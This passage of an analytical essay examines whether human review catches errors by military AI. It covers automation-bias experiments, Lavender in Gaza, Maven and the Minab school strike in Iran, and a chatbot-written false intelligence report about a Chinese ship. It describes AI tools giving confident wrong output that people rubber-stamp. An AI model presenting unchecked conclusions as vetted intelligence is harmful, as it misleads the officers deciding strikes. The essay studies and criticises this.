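| *Gloucester*, 1991 | Under a minute | Perhaps a height reading from a second radar | Good, from watching many jets | Apparently yes |
| Test data, November 1979 | Six to eight minutes | Satellites and radars | Partial; nobody yet knew the cause | Yes |
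| Faulty chip, June 1980 | A few minutes to disbelieve it, 32 to end the conference | Satellites, radars and other command posts | Partial; NORAD couldn't see what it was sending | Yes, but procedure required precautions |
| Petrov, 1983 | About five minutes | Very little in time | Good | Yes, but at personal risk |

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) suggests that people who ask for a human in the loop imagine someone like Petrov, and contrasts that comforting picture with a recent false report about a Chinese ship. Petrov is a poor model for designing such a role because he had almost no independent information and accepted that he might go to prison for his decision. He said a general later reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm.

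The American warning staff are a better model because they could see the sensor data behind the computer's warning. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders in a nuclear crisis may not have that advantage. They may not know that AI has shaped the intelligence they receive, or may have no time to question how. A second report would be a weak check on the first if the same software had shaped both.

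### Skill, expectation and luck

A rough calculation shows how much the chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. NORAD's spokesmen said that faulty equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. Suppose it causes two false alarms a year, and an officer expects a surprise attack once a century. An alarm then has about a 1 in 200 chance of being real. If a crisis makes an attack seem 50 times more likely, the chance rises to 1 in 5.

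If the sensors detect nothing, and they would miss only 1 real attack in 100, the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 1 in 20,000 in calm times and 1 in 400 in the crisis. These inputs are invented, but they show why officers with good independent evidence can judge correctly even when they expect an attack. Petrov lacked such evidence, so he had to rely much more on what he expected.

His specific idea of how an American attack would begin helped him judge correctly. He had reason not to assume that all was well, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with the United States were very tense. The captain of the *Sides* had also asked whether an aircraft was behaving like an attacker. The *Vincennes* crew expected an attack in more general terms, so they had less to compare with what they saw.

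Such a specific expectation can still fail if an enemy attacks in an unusual way. The senators asked whether the warning staff could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of erroneous data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one. Officers who have learned to treat every alarm as false will judge correctly while no attack occurs, but will misjudge the first real one.

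Riley's case is better evidence of skill, because he had let the jets pass and fired at the missile, so he wasn't giving the same answer every time. But he too was expecting trouble. The ships were approaching within ten miles of the coast, and the British despatch describes growing concern about Iraqi shore defences. If Klein is right about the cue, an American jet returning unusually low that morning would have emerged from the radar clutter in the same place, and Riley might have been just as sure it was a missile.

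## How often do people catch a machine's mistake in experiments?

Experimenters can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes by planting mistakes and counting how many of them people notice, which accident reports can't show. In some tasks participants rejected only about one wrong answer in five, while in others they probably rejected most wrong answers. Much of the difference seems to depend on how good participants were at the task themselves and whether they used the evidence in front of them.

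Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong prompt, as the Patriot crew did when it fired at the Tornado. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a targeting officer may approve a strike without learning that there is a school next door, because the software raised no warning. Asking her to approve each strike does little to prevent this second kind of error.

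### Students, airline pilots and missile operators

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) reports the best-known early experiment. Eighty students tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to events in a simulated flight task. Half had a computerised aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid was usually right, and the researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right.

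Students who relied on the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce. Students without the aid missed only 3% of the same events, so the gauges can't have been hard to read. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The gauges were accurate and independent of the aid, but having the aid gave students a reason to stop checking them.

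Airline pilots made similar errors in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The 25 pilots missed about half of the automation failures that came without a warning. They also shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, although the other engine readings were normal. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not appeared, much as the *Vincennes* crew remembered a descent that had not happened. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

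Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became an engineering researcher, studied operators who had to redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight when an urgent new target appeared. The software either recommended a missile or left more of the comparison to the operator. Correct recommendations saved time, but operators tended to accept a recommendation even when a better missile was available. Cummings concluded that designers should be cautious about having software recommend a single answer for decisions that are both urgent and unpredictable.

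### Friend or foe in ten seconds

These early studies were small, but *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

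Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's questions about AI correctly. The results for people with the most background therefore depend mainly on their reported familiarity and experience, and are weak evidence about people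 who understand how the systems fail.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The cadets changed their answer after receiving advice 6.5% of the time, and the public did so 11.6% of the time. The paper's summary statistics give higher figures, 14% and 23%, but in both cases the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

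The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how much the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5% of the time when it had been tested extensively and 4.6% when it was still being tested, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Neither group responded very differently to an AI than to a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

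Skill at the task may explain much of the gap. In the untimed practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. People who can see the answer have good reason to ignore advice, while those who are guessing lose nothing by taking it. Skill alone doesn't explain why the cadets responded to the adviser's testing record, but they may have taken more care over the task and so read the description more carefully.

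In the easier rounds, where the aircraft's shape was enough to identify it, the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. That appears to be a share of all 1,592 rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. If half the advice was wrong, people switched to a wrong answer in about 18% of the rounds with wrong advice. If they also began with the right answer only about half the time, as in the practice rounds, then roughly a third of those who began with the right answer abandoned it when the advice was wrong.

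Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much greater deference in a 2024 paper on simulated drone strikes. More than 500 people took part in two experiments, one in a laboratory and one online. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a random opinion, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, including about two-thirds of the time in the online experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

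Holbrook's team warned participants that the robot could be wrong, and showed them pictures of civilians and of the destruction caused by strikes so that they would take the task seriously. The warning evidently wasn't enough. But participants could check the robot only against their memory of a briefly shown image, and they had no way to learn that its advice was random. Switching to the robot's answer was sensible for anyone who assumed it was more reliable than their own memory. The experiment is good evidence that people give an unknown machine too much credit when they are unsure of themselves, but we can infer less from it about people who can look at the evidence again.

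### Did a 30-second limit triple the odds of following a faulty AI?

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a more recent preprint from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reports that a 30-second limit hardly changed how often people solving brain-teasers followed an AI's wrong advice. In a student newspaper opinion piece, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) wrote that the limit "roughly tripled the odds" of surrendering to a faulty AI rather than overriding it. That figure does come from the preprint, but using it this way in the debate about military AI is misleading.

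The brain-teasers are puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the obvious answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot got 46% right. Those who had one got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was faulty. People who consulted the faulty chatbot followed it 80% of the time.

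The second experiment gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and another 257 as long as they liked. People who consulted the faulty chatbot followed it 74.6% of the time without a limit and 72.3% with one. The claim that the odds tripled comes from a separate analysis that pooled all the experiments and sorted responses to wrong advice into three groups. The approximate shares, some of them worked out from the differences that Shaw and Nave report, are:

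| Response to a wrong answer from the chatbot | Without a deadline or rewards | 30-second limit | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 76% | 80% | 58% |
| Rejected it and found the right answer | 18% | 6% | 37% |
| Rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong | 6% | 14% | 5% |

The odds compare only the first two rows. Without a deadline, about four people followed the wrong answer for every one who corrected it, compared with about 13 under the deadline. The ratio tripled mainly because fewer people found the right answer. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true change could be very small or close to tenfold.

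An officer approving a strike has a different job. If the software picks the wrong building, she can prevent the mistake by saying no, even if she doesn't know which building is right. By that standard, the people in the last row of the table would count as successes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a deadline makes people approve more bad recommendations, but better evidence that many people approve them even with plenty of time.

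The deadline may have made people less discerning in another way. Without a deadline, they followed accurate advice 80% of the time and faulty advice 75% of the time. With 30 seconds, they followed accurate advice 67% of the time, less often than they followed faulty advice. The difference between the two conditions wasn't statistically significant, and some of the people who didn't follow good advice may have run out of time. Still, rushing can lead people to reject good advice as well as approve bad advice.

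### What happens when pilots direct drones?

Some experiments have tested trained aircrew on tasks closer to their real work. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Each participant directed four drones against enemy air defences in four missions. A tablet combined the drones' sensor readings to score how likely each of five contacts was to be a real target rather than a decoy. A score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open each drone's readings to check the combined score.

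Participants followed the recommendations less often in missions with mostly bad advice, so they noticed something was wrong. Their average trust was 2.4 out of 5 in those missions, compared with 3.8 in missions with mostly good advice. They still identified fewer contacts correctly when the advice was bad. After each decision, they also received a report on whether they had been right, which a real pilot might not get.

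Scielzo and Lin concluded that trust depended heavily on the first few recommendations in a mission and changed little afterwards. That would be worrying if it held in combat, where a system might work well until an enemy learned how to fool it. But the paper is inconsistent about which mission had wrong advice throughout, so this finding needs checking. The study also doesn't show that pilots caught more errors than novices. The pilots were more inclined to trust technology in general, but they were also about 17 years older on average. Both researchers worked for the simulator company that funded the study.

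Experience with the equipment may help people distrust the right part of a system. Nordot's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* tested for a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable drone lowers a person's trust in all the others. Experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. This matters because a pilot who ignores the whole formation over one faulty drone loses good information. But an unreliable drone is easier to identify when there are others to compare it with, and a person using a single piece of targeting software has no such comparison.

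Other aircrew studies measure the benefits of automation more than people's ability to catch its errors. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), participants did combat-related tasks during real aerial manoeuvres while software appeared to fly the aircraft. A system that helped them divide their attention improved their task performance and reduced their workload. It also raised their trust, which is an improvement only if the software is reliable.

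In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (2026), Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues tested an AI that offered to take over some of the flying in a simulated fighter. Missed strikes fell from 33% without assistance to 8% with the AI, and workload fell too. But the AI condition always came last of the three conditions in each round of the same mission, so practice probably accounts for some of the improvement.

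Published accounts of the US Air Force's 2025 trials of AI-made battle plans also don't report how often officers spotted the software's bad plans. Major General Robert Claude said that in one trial the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human planners took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans were workable. The Air Force reported that in a later trial 97% of the plans from the best software were viable, compared with 48% of the human planners' plans.

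### Are trained operators better than novices?

These studies suggest that knowing the task helps people catch mistakes more than a military background or general familiarity with AI does. The cadets had the most encouraging results, but they were also much better at recognising the aircraft. The airline pilots knew their task very well and still missed failures, perhaps because years of reliable automation had given them little reason to look for them. There is too little evidence on working military operators to say how much their catch rate would improve with training.

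Long experience with a reliable system may even make people worse at catching its mistakes. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks. They detected about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 80% when its reliability kept changing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that also found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If software is right 97% of the time, only about one plan in 33 is bad, and a reviewer may stop checking before seeing one.

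### Deadlines and heavy workloads are different problems

A deadline limits how long a person can spend on one decision, while a heavy workload divides her attention among several. Parasuraman's participants detected failures well when monitoring was their only task, so workload caused much of their difficulty when they had other tasks as well. Someone watching a drone feed for three hours while answering messages faces the same difficulty, even though no single decision is urgent.

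Scielzo and Lin tried to raise workload by making some fishing boats in the simulation turn hostile, which forced participants to fly around them. This change had no consistent effect on performance, and the researchers suspect that avoiding the boats wasn't demanding enough. In one of the harder missions, participants who reported a higher workload identified fewer contacts correctly and followed fewer of the machine's recommendations. Overloaded people don't always rely on the machine, and some may stop using it because reading its output is one more thing to do.

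Research discussed by Hou and colleagues found that people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to look at a case beforehand. More time after the suggestion helped them evaluate it and reduced blind agreement. In the friend-or-foe experiments, everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. An operator who sees the word "hostile" before she has looked at the track starts from the machine's answer, so she may defer to it more often than the participants did.

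### What reduces the bias?

Rewards and feedback produced the clearest improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiments. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed accurate advice more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

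Soldiers already have much stronger incentives than 20 cents. They often lack feedback, though, since an officer who approves a strike may not find out for months whether the target was what the software said it was. The experiment combined the rewards with feedback, so it can't show which had more effect. Even with both, participants followed the faulty chatbot more than half the time.

Training can help if people see the machine fail during it. In a 2008 study by Elin Bahner and colleagues, people learned to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might. Some still followed a wrong diagnosis later.

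Explanations are less dependable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found designs work best when they make people think critically about the machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The Wharton chatbot, for example, gave a reason for every wrong answer.

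### When people distrust a machine that is right

People can also reject good advice from a machine, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Officers in a targeting cell might similarly stop using a tool that makes fewer errors than they do, or ignore a correct warning that civilians are present.

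Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as an example, writing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected its answer. The system's output was less clear than that suggests, because a separate display showed a stray military code. The crew mostly misread and overlooked good data rather than rejecting a clear answer. Still, better use of that data would probably have saved the airliner, so an experiment that counts only how often people accept wrong recommendations will miss part of the danger.

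### What a laboratory leaves out

Most of these participants sat safely at a screen for less than two hours and could disagree with the machine without consequences. A junior officer who rejects a recommendation may have to explain herself to a commander who wants the strike, so she might approve more recommendations than a student would. Fear might make her accept the first answer offered, or it might make her more careful with a decision that could kill someone.

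The experiments also make wrong advice far more common than it would be in a system a military would choose to use. Half of the Wharton chatbot's answers were wrong, and Holbrook's robot was no more accurate than chance. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so laboratory results may overstate how often an operator who sees one failure in months would catch it. But unlike most participants, such an operator knows her equipment and has colleagues to consult.

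A second person may help less than one would expect. In a study that Skitka, Mosier and colleagues published in 2000, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation hadn't flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. Two people who watch the same aid can make the same mistake, much as Ramos's machine-gunners repeated his snipers' error.

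## What happens when AI speeds up the choice of targets?

Outsiders learn about AI in targeting from leaks, official statements and press accounts of an inquiry that the Pentagon hasn't published. These sources show fairly clearly that software has cut much of the work of assembling a target list from hours to minutes. They include much less evidence about how long people then spend checking the list. Working headquarters also don't normally plant mistakes in their target lists to see how many the staff catch.

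### How a place becomes a target

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* relays a six-step outline of the American targeting process from Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a no-strike list of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with the available bombs and missiles, and a lawyer tells the commander what consequences various strikes would have. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue orders to the units that will carry it out.

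Software can speed up several of these steps, starting with merging data. In an invented example, a drone photographs trucks outside a warehouse, a sensor picks up a military radio nearby, and an old database lists the site as an ammunition depot. The software matches the three records by place and time and presents them as one entry. It ranks that entry against others by the commander's goals and suggests a weapon. An analyst confirms what the place is, a lawyer considers whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and the commander approves or refuses the strike.

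An analyst who reads the three records separately can see that one of them is years old, but she may miss this if the screen shows only a merged entry labeled "ammunition depot". If, for example, 2% of sites changed use each year, about 13% of labels would be wrong after seven years (1 − 0.98⁷). If the ranking ignores the age of a label, a school in a former headquarters will rank as high as a real headquarters. The lawyer and the commander may then assume the label is right when they judge the strike, so several people can approve it without anyone checking what the building is now.

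### Twenty seconds for each person in Gaza

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published the best-known testimony about hurried approval, in which six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender. They said that it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected fighters. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Often the only check was whether the person was a man. Keating quotes the report's description of staff as a "rubber stamp".

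According to the same testimony, Lavender had marked about 10% of the people on its list by mistake, and the army knew this because it had checked a sample by hand. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a policeman, a fighter's brother or a man who shared a fighter's name.

Reviewing 37,000 names once takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Working ten hours a day, 100 officers could finish the longer review in under two weeks. In practice, the list kept changing, and a suspect whom the army had located might move. But most of these people were not about to fire on the officers reviewing them, so the army largely chose how fast to work.

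The Israeli military disputed the account. In a statement to *The Guardian*, it said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two sides disagree partly about what to call the software, but their more important disagreement is about how officers checked targets. Both sides could be accurate about the checking, because officers under pressure may skip an examination that the rules require. Six anonymous officers can't establish how common the 20-second check was, but their accounts agree on the main points, and the military has not published approval records that contradict them.

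Commentators have since extended these claims to Iran on weaker grounds. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* quotes the journalist Jacob Ward, who said in March 2026 that Israel was using the same systems there. It also quotes Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, who suggested that Israel bombed Police Park in Tehran because AI had mistaken it for a police facility based on its name. Parsi was guessing from the name and from Israel's attacks on government buildings, and a hurried human analyst could have made the same mistake.

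### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The United States used a system called Maven in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project of the 2010s to analyse drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. Defense One reports that the present system mainly generates targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage after a strike.

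The most detailed account of Maven's use in Iran is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and is now used between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), has claimed that AI can help his planners do hours or days of work in seconds.

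Reports conflict about the role of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic and available to Maven users. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One, drawing on Joshi, writes that Claude doesn't directly recommend targets but helps Maven's other parts work together and makes the system easier to use.

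The figure of 1,000 may refer to strikes rather than the software's suggestions. Military Times, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. If both numbers are right, many of the targets probably came from work staff did before the war.

### Did each target get 86 seconds or 29 minutes?

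If one team had reviewed 1,000 targets one at a time for 24 hours straight, it would have had about 86 seconds for each, hardly enough for an analyst to open a file and compare two images. If 20 teams had divided the list, each target could have had about 29 minutes, which might be enough to notice that a building has changed.

Adding more people to the same line wouldn't give each person more time per target. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each see every target in turn, the line still has to finish one every 86 seconds. Each target spends more than four minutes in the process, but each person has at most 86 seconds to look at it.

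These figures don't show how long anyone spent on each target. Militaries distinguish *deliberate* targeting, which is planned in advance, from *dynamic* targeting, which deals with targets that appear during the fighting. A naval base doesn't move, so staff could have examined it weeks or years before the war. If one team had worked ten hours a day for the 30 days before the war, it would have had 18 minutes per target, and 20 teams would have had six hours per target. The total also leaves out any targets the reviewers rejected. If they rejected half of the proposals, they examined 2,000 targets to approve 1,000, and had half as long for each.

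Better evidence of haste comes from the officials, who told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets. They did not say how much time they had for each one. Planners wanted to move fast to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Once the attack had begun, any Iranian missile that survived could kill Americans. But Washington decided when the war would start, so it could first have finished checking buildings that had stood in the same place for years.

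### How a school stayed in a targeting database

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a military facility.

The change had been visible for years. According to Defense One, *The New York Times* reported that a fence had separated the school from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images examined by Bloomberg show separate walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

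An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report. The tool was not linked to the official targeting database, and the remarks never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years without correcting its entry.

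*The New York Times* also found that targeting officials were using imagery last updated seven years earlier. If that figure is exact, their latest image dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the pitch and the painted walls. A newer image would have made the school easier to recognise, but someone who asked what the building was might have been able to tell from the old one.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering data by hand. The US Government Accountability Office criticised its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020, and its replacement is years behind schedule. MIDB also holds the military's no-strike lists, so a reviewer who checked the school against them would have been consulting the same database in which it was mislabelled.

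Correcting such records takes far longer than assembling them into a list. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update several thousand old targets there. If they updated 4,000 in a year, checking 1,000 would have taken about three months. Maven can arrange the same 1,000 records in minutes, but that doesn't make them more accurate.

### The checks that failed before the strike

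The site entered Maven with its old label. Centcom had put the Revolutionary Guard's navy high on its list, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company wasn't responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Those staff were relying on a check that Palantir didn't consider its job, much as the F-15 pilots in 1994 relied on a radar crew in which nobody felt responsible for tracking the helicopters.

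US doctrine also provides for *target vetting*, an optional step in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but according to The Decoder, it is unclear whether the command used this procedure.

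The Pentagon also had specialist teams that might have asked what was inside the building. They mapped where civilians lived and worked and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team fell from ten people to one. None of the specialists reviewed the Minab site. Their review had become routine but wasn't mandatory, and the officials weren't sure it would have caught the mistake.

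The shortage of targeting staff began before those cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reports.

Reports differ on how many people died. The September investigation gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Bloomberg's June report gave nearly 200 dead, including about 120 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab put the final toll at 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence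 review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iranian state media, gives 168 dead, and Defense One's earlier article gives 175. The prosecutor's count is the most specific, but he is an official of a government at war with the United States, and no independent body appears to have confirmed his list.

### Is there evidence that AI chose the school?

Whether AI chose the school is unproven. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified it as a target and whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. Officials have since told reporters that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but that doesn't establish that the system picked the building. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* states that no evidence shows Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack independently. The published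 accounts don't make clear whether an algorithm ranked the school as a first-day target or staff did so while using Maven.

The Pentagon's report might settle this. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but by mid-October 2026 senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon says publicly that the investigation is continuing. The United States has not accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

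Defense One infers from the strike that the speed of choosing targets overwhelmed the military's ability to verify them. Speed can be only part of the explanation, because the database entry had been wrong for years before the rush to choose targets. Slower targeting has failed in the same way. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the site as the headquarters of an arms agency, and neither the maps nor the databases used to check it showed that the embassy had moved there.

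Speed probably mattered at the end, when a person with a current image and a few minutes might still have removed the school from the list. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had a duty to take every feasible step to confirm that the school was a military target, and that its failure to do so "went beyond negligence". At least one useful check was feasible, because commercial satellite images showed the playground.

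After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag facts that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging but hard to assess, since nobody has said how many bad targets they missed. They also can't find a note in a system Maven can't access. Some targeting experts want an automated comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, which could have caught the Minab error if the public map was right. A reviewer would still have to check each warning, and might take the absence of a warning as proof that a target was sound.

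### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also introduce errors of its own. In September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. The intelligence report stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of how the mistake happened.

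An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the error and called off the operation.

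The formatting may have done as much harm as the wrong answer. Officers trust a standard intelligence report partly because they assume an analyst weighed the sources before writing it. The chatbot used the same format without weighing the sources. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

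According to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, CNN relied on four anonymous sources and couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. One source said the AI report had "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. It isn't publicly known whether a routine procedure prompted the closer look that caught the mistake or someone happened to have doubts.

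Still, people had time to catch the false report, and they did. A cargo ship covers perhaps 500 nautical miles in a day, so the US military could have questioned the analyst before launching any aircraft. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. One source said this wasn't the only such case. If so, the number of false reports that nobody caught in time is more important, but it isn't public.

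### More time for review, or more targets?

Military officials present AI as an aid to human judgement. In a video message in March, Cooper said that AI tools search huge volumes of data within seconds, which lets leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The implied argument is that if software does the searching and sorting, people have more time for the decisions that matter. That is reasonable, because an analyst can't examine a target while she is copying coordinates between databases. But Cooper promised faster decisions, and he did not say that people would spend longer reviewing them.

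Suppose a staff takes eight hours to assemble a list of 50 targets and two hours to check it, or 2.4 minutes per target. If software cuts the assembly to a few minutes, the staff can spend almost the whole ten hours on checking, or nearly 12 minutes per target. Or they can keep the two-hour check and get through almost five lists in the same ten hours. Each target then gets as much attention as before, but if the share of mistakes stays the same, the staff approve almost five times as many mistaken targets.

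In Iran, the administration used at least some of the gain to strike more targets sooner. It had also reduced the number of people assigned to look for civilians, so the software's speed didn't lead to more checks for them. This doesn't refute the officials' argument, because another commander could use the same software to lengthen reviews. But several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology is increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly.

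Critics testified on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and three research organisations. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped. In their view, an approval shows that someone allowed a strike to proceed, but no longer shows that the person exercised any judgement about it. At Minab, the usual sequence of analysts, lawyers and commanders didn't stop a strike on a building that had been a school for years.

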